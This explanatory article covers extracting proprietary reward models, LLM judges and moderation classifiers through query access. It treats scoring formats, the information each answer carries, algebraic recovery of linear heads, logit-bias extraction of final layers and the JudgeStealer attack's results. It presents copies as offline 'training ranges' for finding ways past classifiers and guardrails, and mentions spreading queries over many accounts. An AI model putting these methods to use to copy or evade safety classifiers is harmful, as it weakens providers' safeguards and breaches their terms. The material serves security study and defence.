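# Extracting proprietary reward models through query access, and the risks it creates

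## What are reward models, judges and moderation classifiers, and what is extraction?

Scoring models are machine-learning models that assess text. Companies use them to tell good replies from bad ones when training chatbots, and to catch material that their rules forbid when running them, because people are too slow and expensive to do it all. There are three main kinds. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, having learned from examples of what people (or other AI systems) prefer. Developers use the score to train a language model or to pick the best of several outputs. A judge is a general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score, compare or rank responses. A moderation classifier labels or scores text as allowed or disallowed under a content policy.

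Many of these models are proprietary but answer queries from outsiders, usually through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's. Each answer reveals some information about the model. Extraction means collecting enough answers to build a copy that behaves like the original, without access to the original's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Whoever holds the copy can use it to privately probe how a system used to train or police somebody else's AI is likely to behave.

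### Training a reward model from comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons. For each comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The model learns to produce scores from these choices, so people don't have to assign them. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the method step by step.

The method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that response a beats response b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as exp(r) lets the score r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) then leaves

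P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%.

To produce r, developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. They then adjust the weights so that the preferences people actually recorded become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the following quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

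loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen response at 2 and the rejected one at 1, the loss is 0.31. Reversing the scores raises the loss to 1.31 and makes the resulting adjustment to the model nearly three times as strong. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affects training.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The added constant can even differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change the loss, the pairwise accuracy or the ranking within that prompt. The absolute level of a score is therefore arbitrary. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2024) produces scores that can be compared for the same prompt but not across prompts. Some developers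 instead train on numerical ratings, using a regression loss that penalises the distance between score and rating, which does fix the level.

Copying a reward model is a little easier because the overall level of its scores for each prompt is arbitrary. If a copy scores every response to one prompt five points higher than the original does, and every response to another prompt two points lower, it will still pick the same best response from any set of responses to either prompt. Doubling all the scores also preserves every ranking, but it changes the probabilities and would give a language model in training a different signal.

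### What each kind of model returns, and to whom

Assessments of text come in three formats. Pointwise scoring rates one response, pairwise scoring compares two, and listwise scoring puts several in order. A reward model scores pointwise, and sorting its scores gives pairwise and listwise results. Ranking K responses produces K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. A prompted judge can use any of the formats, but its verdicts may differ between them. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that preferences computed from judges' pointwise scores matched the same judges' direct pairwise verdicts about 89% of the time.

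A query to a reward model consists of a prompt and a response, and the model returns one or a few numbers with no explanation. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, the query is a question about what to see in Paris and an answer to it. The model returns five scores, including 1.26 for helpfulness, 0.43 for correctness and 3.34 for coherence. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its reward models, so nobody needs to extract them, but the example shows what a customer of a closed model would receive. Developers who train reward models only for their own use have no reason to offer such an interface, and without one, outsiders cannot query the model.

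Judges are easier to reach, because anyone with an account for a general language model can turn it into one. A widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, gives the judge a question and two answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Customers can also use a general model in ways its provider never intended to sell. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek sent Anthropic's model Claude grading tasks with a rubric, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A business can also write its own rubric into a hidden prompt and sell the resulting scores. An attacker would then be copying the combined behaviour of the model and the rubric.

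OpenAI runs a free moderation service that accepts text and images. It returns an overall flag and, for each category of harm, a true-or-false label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Other classifiers are hidden inside a guardrail, which is any part of a deployed system that blocks or alters inputs or outputs (a guardrail can also consist of the language model's own refusals). People who use such a product see only whether their message goes through, not the classifier's scores.

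### Extraction and its neighbours

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the extraction procedure. The attacker sends a set of inputs to the model, records its outputs, and uses the input-output pairs to train another model to match those outputs as closely as possible. The model under attack is called the victim, and the copy is called the surrogate. The query budget is the number of outputs the attacker can collect.

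Extraction differs from the theft of weights in that it doesn't require breaking into a computer. A thief who gets the weight file has an exact copy of the victim model, which queries cannot provide. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. For example, in a common type of network, one can double the numbers going into an artificial neuron and halve those coming out, and no query will reveal the change. The most an attacker can get through queries is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the victim model on every possible input.

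Recovering a hidden prompt is a different attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls prompt extraction and lists separately from model extraction. A judge's hidden prompt would contain the grading rubric. An attacker who obtained it would know the criteria but would still need a model to apply them. If the judge runs on a commercial language model, the attacker could perhaps rent the same one instead of training one.

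Distillation is closely related to extraction because it uses the same technique, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and says leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. It complained that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. The legitimate and illegitimate cases differ in whether the model's owner gave permission, not in the training procedure.

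### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can be good in two senses, which come apart wherever the victim makes mistakes. Accuracy measures how often the surrogate gives the right answer. Fidelity measures how often it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, write the second as a simple proportion:

fidelity = (inputs on which surrogate and victim agree) / (inputs tested).

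High accuracy is weak evidence that a surrogate closely copies its victim. Suppose a moderation classifier answers only yes or no and labels 90 out of 100 texts correctly. A surrogate that labels all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it agrees with the victim on only 90 texts. A surrogate that repeats every answer of the victim has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. If a surrogate also labels 90 texts correctly but mislabels ten different ones, it agrees with the victim on only 80.

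Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on the attacker's goal. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a useful model without the cost of developing it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original. For theft, accuracy is enough, and a surrogate that corrects the victim's errors is even better. Reconnaissance needs fidelity because the attacker is looking for those errors. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, a more accurate surrogate would rate them fairly, and a search for weaknesses in that surrogate would find the surrogate's own, which may be of no use against the victim. An input that fools the surrogate is said to transfer if it also fools the victim, and Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher fidelity makes transfer more common.

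Agreement is easy to define for a classifier with a fixed set of labels, but for a reward model it might mean the same number, a number within some margin, or the same winner in a pair, and each definition gives a different percentage. The choice of test inputs also matters. A surrogate may agree with the victim on ordinary text but disagree on the strange inputs an attacker would try, so fidelity measured on everyday prompts can overstate how useful the copy is for finding flaws. Jagielski and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers: an attacker looking for inputs that fool the victim cares about agreement on altered images as well as natural ones. They also doubt that training on a victim's answers can ever produce a functionally equivalent copy. The language-model literature still treats capability and fidelity as separate measures, and the benchmark *Do Defenses Against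 LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports them separately for surrogates.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model states what security researchers assume about an attacker. For scoring models, the usual threat model assumes limited access. Sun and colleagues assume a malicious but otherwise ordinary user of the service, who submits queries and sees only what the interface returns. With this black-box access, the attacker does not know the victim model's weights, architecture or training data. On their own machines, attackers are free to use public text or generate their own, and to train any surrogate model they have the resources for. They rarely need to start from scratch, since several of the attacks on language models that Sun and colleagues review adapt an existing model.

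NIST notes that black-box access varies in how much control the user has over the model's output and how detailed that output is, for example whether it includes probabilities with the text. A confidence score for each of a dozen categories gives an attacker more information than a single flag.

The main constraint on an attacker is the query budget, which price, rate limits and the risk of detection all reduce. Some real services still have large free allowances. NVIDIA offered 100,000 free calls to anyone who signed up, according to its model card. The free tier of OpenAI's moderation model, *omni-moderation-latest*, permits 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day, or 150,000 a month. These limits apply to each account, so a determined organisation may be able to multiply them by using many accounts, as with the 24,000 in Anthropic's report. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model,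 so a surrogate trained on today's scores may match the service less closely over time.

The surrogate is a white box to the attacker, who can inspect its weights and use them to calculate which changes to an input will move the score, while the victim remains a black box. Querying the surrogate takes only computing time and leaves no trace in the provider's logs. RAND's short guide *Model Extraction* compares stolen models to "training ranges" on which attackers can look for vulnerabilities before they approach the original. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, likewise treat extraction as an attack that enables others, including recovering training data and constructing inputs that mislead the victim.

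### From small classifiers to language-model judges

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the formal study of extraction through prediction services to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). Cloud companies had begun to let customers upload data, train a small model on it and query the result. The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, a machine-learning service, and then attacked them as an outsider would. With between 650 and 4,013 queries, they built copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They copied Amazon's models by treating the confidence values as equations and solving for the parameters. They measured disagreement both on inputs resembling the training data and on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible inputs, so even this early work considered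 where a copy is faithful to the original.

Tramèr and colleagues gave three reasons why someone might copy a model: to avoid paying for queries, to learn about private training data, and as a "stepping stone to evasion". The third reason applied to models that detect spam, malware or suspicious network traffic, because knowledge of the detector helps an adversary get past it.

Researchers later moved from these small models to image classifiers with up to about 180 million parameters, and then to translation systems and general language models such as GPT-3.5. In 2026 Sun and colleagues extracted judging behaviour from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, open-weight models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and a dedicated reward model. They describe this as the first extraction work aimed specifically at language-model judges.

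## What does each answer reveal, and how many queries does a copy need?

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how much information each answer reveals and how much of the target model is unknown. Some commercial services return a dozen long decimals for every text, while others return only a refusal. The unknown part can be a few thousand parameters or several billion.

### What today's interfaces return

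OpenAI's free moderation service returns unusually detailed answers. Each contains scores for 13 categories of harm, which OpenAI doesn't round to a few digits. In the sample answer in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a still from a war film scores 0.8599265510337075 for violence and 0.0011643905680426018 for harassment. Developers who use OpenAI's language models can also request these scores with a reply, with one set for the input and another for the output.

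Microsoft's equivalent, Azure AI Content Safety, rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on a whole-number severity scale from 0 to 7. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, customers can instead choose a trimmed scale, which merges neighbouring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6. Images always get the trimmed scale.

Google's Perspective API scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the API will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February.

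Hosted reward models return raw numbers. NVIDIA lists the output of one of its reward endpoints as a single decimal number ("One Single Float"). The Paris example in the previous section came from software that customers run themselves, and the five scores quoted there were shortened. NVIDIA prints the helpfulness score, for instance, as 1.2578125. All five printed scores fit exactly into eight significant binary digits, the precision of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. A score may therefore hold less detail than its decimals suggest, even if nobody has deliberately rounded it.

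A judge running on a general language model returns text. Some models can also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents an option to return them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. With that option, a customer could tell whether a verdict of "A" was nearly certain or close to even. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities among the features that the company's newest models don't support. If a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, a copier can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but each repetition uses part of the query budget.

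Refusals reveal the least, though some include a reason. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier interrupts a reply from Claude, developers receive a refusal marker, usually with a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The language model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so developers can tell the two apart, which would help someone who wants to copy only the classifier.

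### How much information one answer can hold

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and an answer with N possible values carries at most log2(N) bits. A yes/no label or a comparison of two responses therefore carries at most 1 bit. Allowing ties raises the maximum for a comparison to 1.58 bits, and a score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.32 bits. Azure's eight severity levels carry up to 3 bits per category, or 12 across all four categories, and the trimmed scale reduces that total to 8.

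A ranking reveals less information than the number of comparisons in it suggests, because many of the comparisons follow from the others: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairwise comparisons, but there are only 362,880 possible orders, so it reveals at most about 18.5 bits.

An unrounded number can carry far more information than a label. A 16-bit score carries up to 16 bits, and a decimal with 16 significant digits carries up to about 53. In principle, OpenAI's 13 scores could carry nearly 700 bits per answer, although the last few digits help a copier only if the model computes that precisely.

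An answer that the copier could have predicted carries less information than the maximum. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, found that an online hate-speech detector queried with randomly chosen sentences could return one label up to 30 times as often as the other. At that ratio, a yes/no answer carries about 0.2 bits on average, so a copier would need about five answers to gain one bit.

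### Solving for the weights of a linear model

The equations that Tramèr and colleagues solved to copy Amazon's models were school algebra. Each of those models was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability p with the logistic function. If the service returns p exactly, the attacker can undo the last step:

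w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + β = log(p / (1 − p)).

The attacker chose the features x and can see p, so only the d weights and the constant are unknown. Each query supplies one equation. With d + 1 randomly chosen inputs, the equations almost certainly have a single solution, which gives the model's weights and constant. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance.

The extra layer that produces a reward model's score, known as the head, has the same form. It works on a list of numbers, g(x), from the language model underneath, known as the backbone:

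score = w·g(x) + b.

If the backbone is a public model that the developer left frozen, so that training changed only the head, a copier can run the backbone and calculate g(x) for any text. For example, if g(x) has only two numbers, three texts with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) might score 5, 3 and 6. The equations are w1 + b = 5, w2 + b = 3 and w1 + w2 + b = 6. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives b = 2, so w1 = 3 and w2 = 1. The copier can now calculate, without querying the provider again, that a text with features (2, 1) will score 9.

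Suppose the backbone produces 4,096 numbers per text, as in LLaMA 7B, an openly available language model from Meta. The head then has 4,097 unknowns: 4,096 weights and one constant. Each score gives one equation, so 4,097 scores determine the head if the scores are exact and none of the equations follows from the others. NVIDIA once offered 100,000 free calls, about 24 times as many as this requires. If the endpoint returned five scores per text from five separate heads, the same 4,097 queries would determine all five.

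This kind of attack has a precedent outside reward models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 attack in which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted the private final layer of models with a public backbone.

A copy needs more queries when the answers are coarser. If each of the 4,097 unknowns takes 16 bits to store, the head contains 65,552 bits, and the answers the copier receives must together contain at least that many bits to guarantee an exact copy of any possible head.

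| Format of the answer | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers that can hold 65,552 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two responses | 1 | 65,552 |
| Comparison allowing ties | 1.58 | 41,359 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.32 | 19,734 |
| Unrounded 16-bit score | 16 | 4,097 |
| Ranking of nine responses | 18.5 | 3,550 |

These figures come from counting alone, and a real copier would need more queries. The 4,097 scores suffice only if every bit of every score is informative, which is unlikely when the scores cluster in a narrow range. Rounding also introduces small errors, which a copier would offset by collecting extra scores and finding the weights that fit them best.

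Comparisons and rankings don't depend on the level or scale of the scores, so no number of them can recover the whole head. They determine only the relative size of the weights, which is enough to reproduce every ranking.

### When the backbone is private

The algebra works only if the copier knows g(x). Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker supplies the features, from indirect ones, in which the service extracts features from raw input by a method the attacker may not know. If the backbone is private, the copier's queries are indirect. Each new text then adds one equation but 4,096 unknown features, so the gap between unknowns and equations grows with every query.

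Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) causes the same problem even if the original backbone was public. Developers who train a reward model usually adjust the backbone along with the head, so the features a copier computes with the public version only resemble the ones inside the victim. Fitting a new head to them gives an approximation, and no number of extra queries will remove its error, because the error comes from the wrong features.

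To recover such a model exactly, the copier would also have to determine the backbone. A backbone the size of LLaMA 7B has about seven billion parameters, or 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. Even if every query returned a perfectly informative 16-bit score, the copier would need at least seven billion queries. This is only a lower bound, so the true number may be much higher, and there may be no practical method.

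### Why an approximate copy needs fewer answers

A copy can be useful without matching the victim's weights, because many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same scores on the texts people actually write. Suppose the frozen-backbone model's score on realistic texts depended almost entirely on 100 combinations of its 4,096 features. A copier who could identify these combinations from the public backbone would have 101 unknowns to solve for, and could make a close copy from around 101 exact scores. The copy might fail on strange texts whose scores depend on the neglected combinations.

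Copiers also start with a pretrained language model that already represents grammar, topic and tone. They need the victim model's answers only to learn its particular scoring standards.

Dai and colleagues' experiments show how small that difference can be for a simple task. They trained classifiers on BERT, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters, and then copied them using only the labels the classifiers returned. One victim labelled film reviews as positive or negative. With 536 random Wikipedia sentences as queries, the surrogates agreed with it on an average of 78.6% of test reviews, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The labels they learned from contained at most 536 bits, about as much as a short sentence. The surrogates were far from perfect, and they had the advantage of being built on BERT, like the victim.

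### Choosing which texts to send

In active learning, a learner uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. Chandrasekaran and colleagues connected this field with extraction in a 2020 paper, which Dai and colleagues class with work on simpler machine-learning models rather than neural networks. Choosing queries this way can reduce the number needed. If a filter gives each text a hidden harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above some cut-off, someone who sends random texts needs on the order of 100 labels to locate the cut-off to within 0.01. Someone who can choose the hidden score of each text needs only seven, because they can start at 0.5, see which side of the cut-off it falls on, and keep halving the remaining interval.

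The same trick works on a linear classifier with 4,096 features if the attacker can set the features freely. The attacker repeatedly halves the distance between a blocked input and an allowed one to find a point on the boundary, and 4,096 such points in general position determine the boundary. At 16 halvings per point, this takes 65,536 queries. That is 16 fewer than the table's figure for comparisons, because the attacker cannot recover the overall scale of the weights from labels and so has one fewer unknown to solve for.

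Tramèr and colleagues adapted earlier algorithms of this kind to services that return only labels. Their copies matched the victims on more than 99% of possible inputs for several types of model, but for some, including neural networks, the attack needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving. Choosing queries carefully mainly helps attackers who get coarse answers, because with exact scores and known features, any 4,097 independent equations are enough.

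Text makes the halving method hard to use, since there is no sentence exactly halfway between two others. Dai and colleagues make this point about the query-selection methods that researchers had developed for images. With text, a copier typically picks queries from a large pool of existing sentences. Dai and colleagues compared several ways of picking them from Wikipedia, repeating each experiment ten times. One victim was a hate-speech classifier:

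| How the copier picked sentences | Agreement with 191 queries | Agreement with 574 queries |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.2% | 47.7% |
| By active learning, choosing those the surrogate was least sure about | 53.2% | 78.7% |
| By relevance to hate speech, then for variety | 75.8% | 81.0% |

With 191 random sentences, agreement was 45.2% in all ten runs, which suggests that the surrogate was giving every text the same label. Few sentences in Wikipedia resemble hate speech, so random queries gave the surrogate very few examples of text the victim would flag. Active learning fixed this once the query budget was large enough. The relevance filter fixed it from the start without using the victim's answers, because the copier picks all the sentences before sending any.

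The benefit was much smaller for a news-topic classifier. With 960 queries, random selection reached 82.3%, active learning 84.0% and the relevance filter 85.3%. Dai and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia articles resemble news, so random sentences were already suitable.

Research on images also suggests that relevant queries matter more than adaptive ones. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, copied a classifier of small photographs with 100,000 queries. They chose public images in a single pass, without feedback from the victim, from categories whose names were similar in meaning to the victim's. Their surrogate labelled 94.4% of test images correctly, against 90.7% for a leading active-learning method with the same number of queries. An older method that generated artificial images reached 40.6% after 20 million queries. Zhu and colleagues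 also improved how the surrogate trained on the answers, so their choice of images doesn't explain the whole difference. Their victims also returned full probabilities, and the percentages measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

### Exact recovery of whole networks

In cryptanalytic extraction, researchers try to recover the weights in every layer of a neural network, treating them like the secret key of a cipher. Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLUs, artificial neurons that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The output of such a network is made up of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope across it reveals that neuron's weights, up to a scaling that no query can detect.

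Carlini and colleagues trace how the attacks developed. In 2019 Milli and colleagues showed that someone who could see the slopes of a two-layer network could copy it almost bit for bit. Jagielski and colleagues then estimated the slopes from outputs alone, by sending two nearly identical inputs and measuring how much the output changed. Later attacks recovered deeper networks. These methods all relied on exact numerical outputs, but Carlini, Shamir and others have since shown that labels alone can be enough to copy ReLU networks. The attacker finds the boundary between two labels and studies its bends instead of the creases in the score. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

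That result is for small image classifiers, and it doesn't extend to the models that companies sell for scoring text. Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons in 2024 why exact attacks failed on commercial language models. The inputs are tokens, so an attacker cannot change one by a tiny amount and see how the output changes. Language models also use other kinds of neuron and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers had extracted exactly, and their interfaces return numbers with limited precision. Reward models and judges built on language models present the same obstacles.

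### How log-probabilities exposed a final layer

However, Carlini and colleagues did recover one layer of several commercial language models exactly, apart from a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. The last layer of a language model turns a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, with about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4. Although each output has a score for every token, the outputs can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the hidden state.

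An attacker can use this to measure the width of a secret model's hidden state. The attacker collects complete lists of token scores for many random prompts until each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists at that point equals the width. Standard matrix algebra on the same lists then recovers the weights of the final layer, up to the hidden transformation. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated the width at 2,047.

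No commercial service returned complete lists, but the researchers could rebuild them by combining two features of OpenAI's API. Customers could see the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and add a bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers used the bias to bring other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and compared each with a token that was always there. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

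With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the final layers of two older models, Ada for $4 and Babbage for $12. Ada took just under 20 million queries but cost so little that a spending limit would have offered little protection. OpenAI confirmed the widths they found, 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting its final layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version, and did not attempt it.

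Hiding the log-probabilities would have slowed the attack without stopping it. An attacker who could still set the bias could raise a token's score until the model output it, then infer the original score from the bias required. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per token score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible, and recovered 18 bits of precision instead of 23.

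After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested several such changes, including removing the bias option or preventing customers from combining it with log-probabilities in the same request. OpenAI still documents both the bias option and log-probabilities for some models.

The attack poses little direct threat to scoring models. It works only when a model returns more numbers than its hidden state contains. A reward model returns one or a few, and OpenAI's moderation service returns 13. Judges are general language models and could be vulnerable if their interfaces allowed it, but an attacker would learn only how the judge turns its final hidden state into words. The layers that determine an essay's score would still be secret, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach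 them.

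## How faithfully have reward models and judges been copied?

The most direct test is JudgeStealer, an attack that Sun and colleagues tried on four judges and one dedicated reward model. Their small surrogates picked the same winner as the victim judge in 74% to 87% of comparisons, but gave the same score out of ten only 28% to 54% of the time. Researchers have also openly trained judges and reward models on GPT-4's verdicts since 2023, which provides a good deal of older evidence.

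### Getting three kinds of label from one

Someone who wants a copy that can score, compare and rank could query the victim model in all three formats, but this uses up the query budget quickly. Sun and colleagues request only scores and derive comparisons and rankings from them. This is reasonable because a judge's verdicts largely agree across formats. They found agreement of 88.70% on average between scores and comparisons, 88.67% between scores and rankings, and 94.95% between comparisons and rankings.

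Suppose a judge gives three responses scores of 8, 6 and 6. The copier can work out that the first response beats each of the others and that the other two tie, which also gives the ranking. Three queries therefore provide three scores, three comparisons and a ranking, which would take seven queries to collect directly. The copier couldn't recover the scores from the comparisons or the ranking, because scores of 10, 2 and 2 would produce the same results.

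About one in nine of the free labels differs from the judge's direct verdict, probably in part because a ten-point scale produces ties between responses that the judge would separate in a side-by-side comparison. The mismatch is worse for weak judges, so the labels are most accurate for the judges most worth copying. Among the Qwen3 models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreement between scores and direct verdicts rose with size and reached nearly 90% at 235 billion parameters.

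### How JudgeStealer chooses questions and trains the copy

Sun and colleagues took questions from two public collections, Alpaca and GPT4All, and gathered three answers to each question from a pool of 25 language models. They prompted the victim model to score each answer from 1 to 10 based on six criteria, including accuracy, depth and creativity.

The attack picks questions in rounds. After a random start, it rates each candidate question on three signals, none of which requires querying the victim:

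- how different the question and its answers are from those already sent, leaving out the most isolated tenth of candidates;
- how unsure the current surrogate is about the scores;
- how easily the surrogate's verdicts shift for bad reasons, such as padding at the start of an answer or a change in the order of two answers.

The victim then scores the answers to the highest-rated questions, and the surrogate trains on the new scores before the next round.

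JudgeStealer also trains the surrogate to treat a near miss as a smaller error than a distant one, whereas ordinary training treats all wrong scores as equally wrong. It does this by spreading a little of the target probability over neighbouring scores. At the initial setting, a victim's score of 7 becomes a target of about 94% for 7, 2.4% each for 6 and 8, and 0.5% each for 5 and 9. The amount of smoothing then adjusts automatically during training. The surrogate's rankings of Alpaca answers matched those of GPT-5.4 63.4% of the time with smoothing and 59.3% without it.

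After the scores, the surrogate trains on the converted comparisons, then on the rankings, and finally on a mixture of all three. Sun and colleagues included the last step because a model that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. When they left it out, exact agreement with GPT-5.4's scores on Alpaca fell from 38.3% to 27.3%.

### How closely the copies matched

Two of the victims, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were closed commercial models. The other two judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have public weights, but the researchers queried them as an outsider would. The surrogates, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, were much smaller. The GPT-5.4 results match those of an experiment with a stated budget of 600 scores, enough for 200 questions with three answers each. With that budget, the attack took 66 minutes on a server with a high-end graphics processor, excluding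 the time to collect the victim's answers.

The table gives the results for the Qwen3-1.7B surrogate. The figures in brackets are for a simple baseline trained on the responses to random questions in all three formats.

| Victim and question set | Same score | Within one point | Same winner of a pair | Same ranking of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Alpaca | 38.3% | 59.1% | 77.1% (56.3%) | 63.5% (63.0%) |
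| GPT-5.4, GPT4All | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% (42.3%) | 63.5% (62.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alpaca | 38.3% | 60.0% | 76.2% (78.9%) | 53.6% (49.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT4All | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% (77.2%) | 60.3% (64.7%) |
| Qwen3-235B, Alpaca | 39.3% | 67.3% | 83.8% (82.7%) | 62.3% (59.3%) |
| Qwen3-235B, GPT4All | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% (79.4%) | 71.0% (70.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alpaca | 50.0% | 59.3% | 85.0% (82.6%) | 62.3% (57.7%) |
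| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT4All | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% (82.9%) | 71.7% (70.0%) |

The paper's headline figures of 73.3% for scores, 87.0% for comparisons and 71.6% for rankings all come from the last row. The 73.3% includes any score within one point of the victim's, and the surrogate gave exactly the same score only 54% of the time.

A surrogate predicted GPT-5.4's Alpaca scores with an average error of 1.78 points. It matched 38.3% of the scores exactly and was off by one point on another 20.8%, so its errors on the remaining 41% must have averaged 3.8 points. A copy like this can often predict which of two answers GPT-5.4 would prefer, but it would often be wrong about the actual score, which someone might need to predict whether an essay would pass a cut-off.

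The prompt allowed 13 possible rankings of three answers, counting ties. The ranking results are therefore more impressive than they look, since blind guessing would succeed about 8% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also tried three more elaborate methods, all designed for copying language models in general, and JudgeStealer beat them on every measure. One of these was LoRD, introduced in *Yes, My LoRD* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024). LoRD uses the gap between the surrogate's outputs and the victim's as a reward signal, whereas older methods train the surrogate to repeat the victim's text. It adapted poorly to judging and picked the same winner as GPT-5.4 in only 46.8% of Alpaca pairs.

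Only random querying beat JudgeStealer in the main results, and it did so five times. On Alpaca, it reproduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's comparisons of answers better than JudgeStealer did with both surrogates. On GPT4All, it reproduced Claude's rankings better with the Qwen surrogate.

### The dedicated reward model

The fifth victim was UniRRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that gives continuous scores from 1 to 5. Exact matches mean little for continuous scores, so Sun and colleagues measured the average error. On Alpaca, the only question set they report for this victim, the Qwen surrogate's scores were off by 0.64 points on average. It chose the same winner as UniRRM in 83.6% of pairs, compared with 76.7% for random querying. It chose the same best answer out of three 79.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for random querying. The Llama surrogate agreed with UniRRM less often, on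 76.6% of pairs and 70.0% of best answers.

These results suggest that a reward model is about as easy to copy as a prompted judge. However, UniRRM's weights are public, and the researchers ran it on their own machines. They didn't test a closed reward model of the kind AI companies use for their own training, and such a model might differ from UniRRM in size, training data and how its scores behave.

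### What the attack's advantage consists of

When Sun and colleagues replaced JudgeStealer's method of choosing questions with random choice and kept everything else, agreement with GPT-5.4 fell from 77.1% to 75.8% on Alpaca pairs and from 78.3% to 74.0% on GPT4All. The random-querying baseline reached only 56.3% and 42.3%, so most of JudgeStealer's improvement over it must come from the free labels and the training procedure rather than from how it chooses questions.

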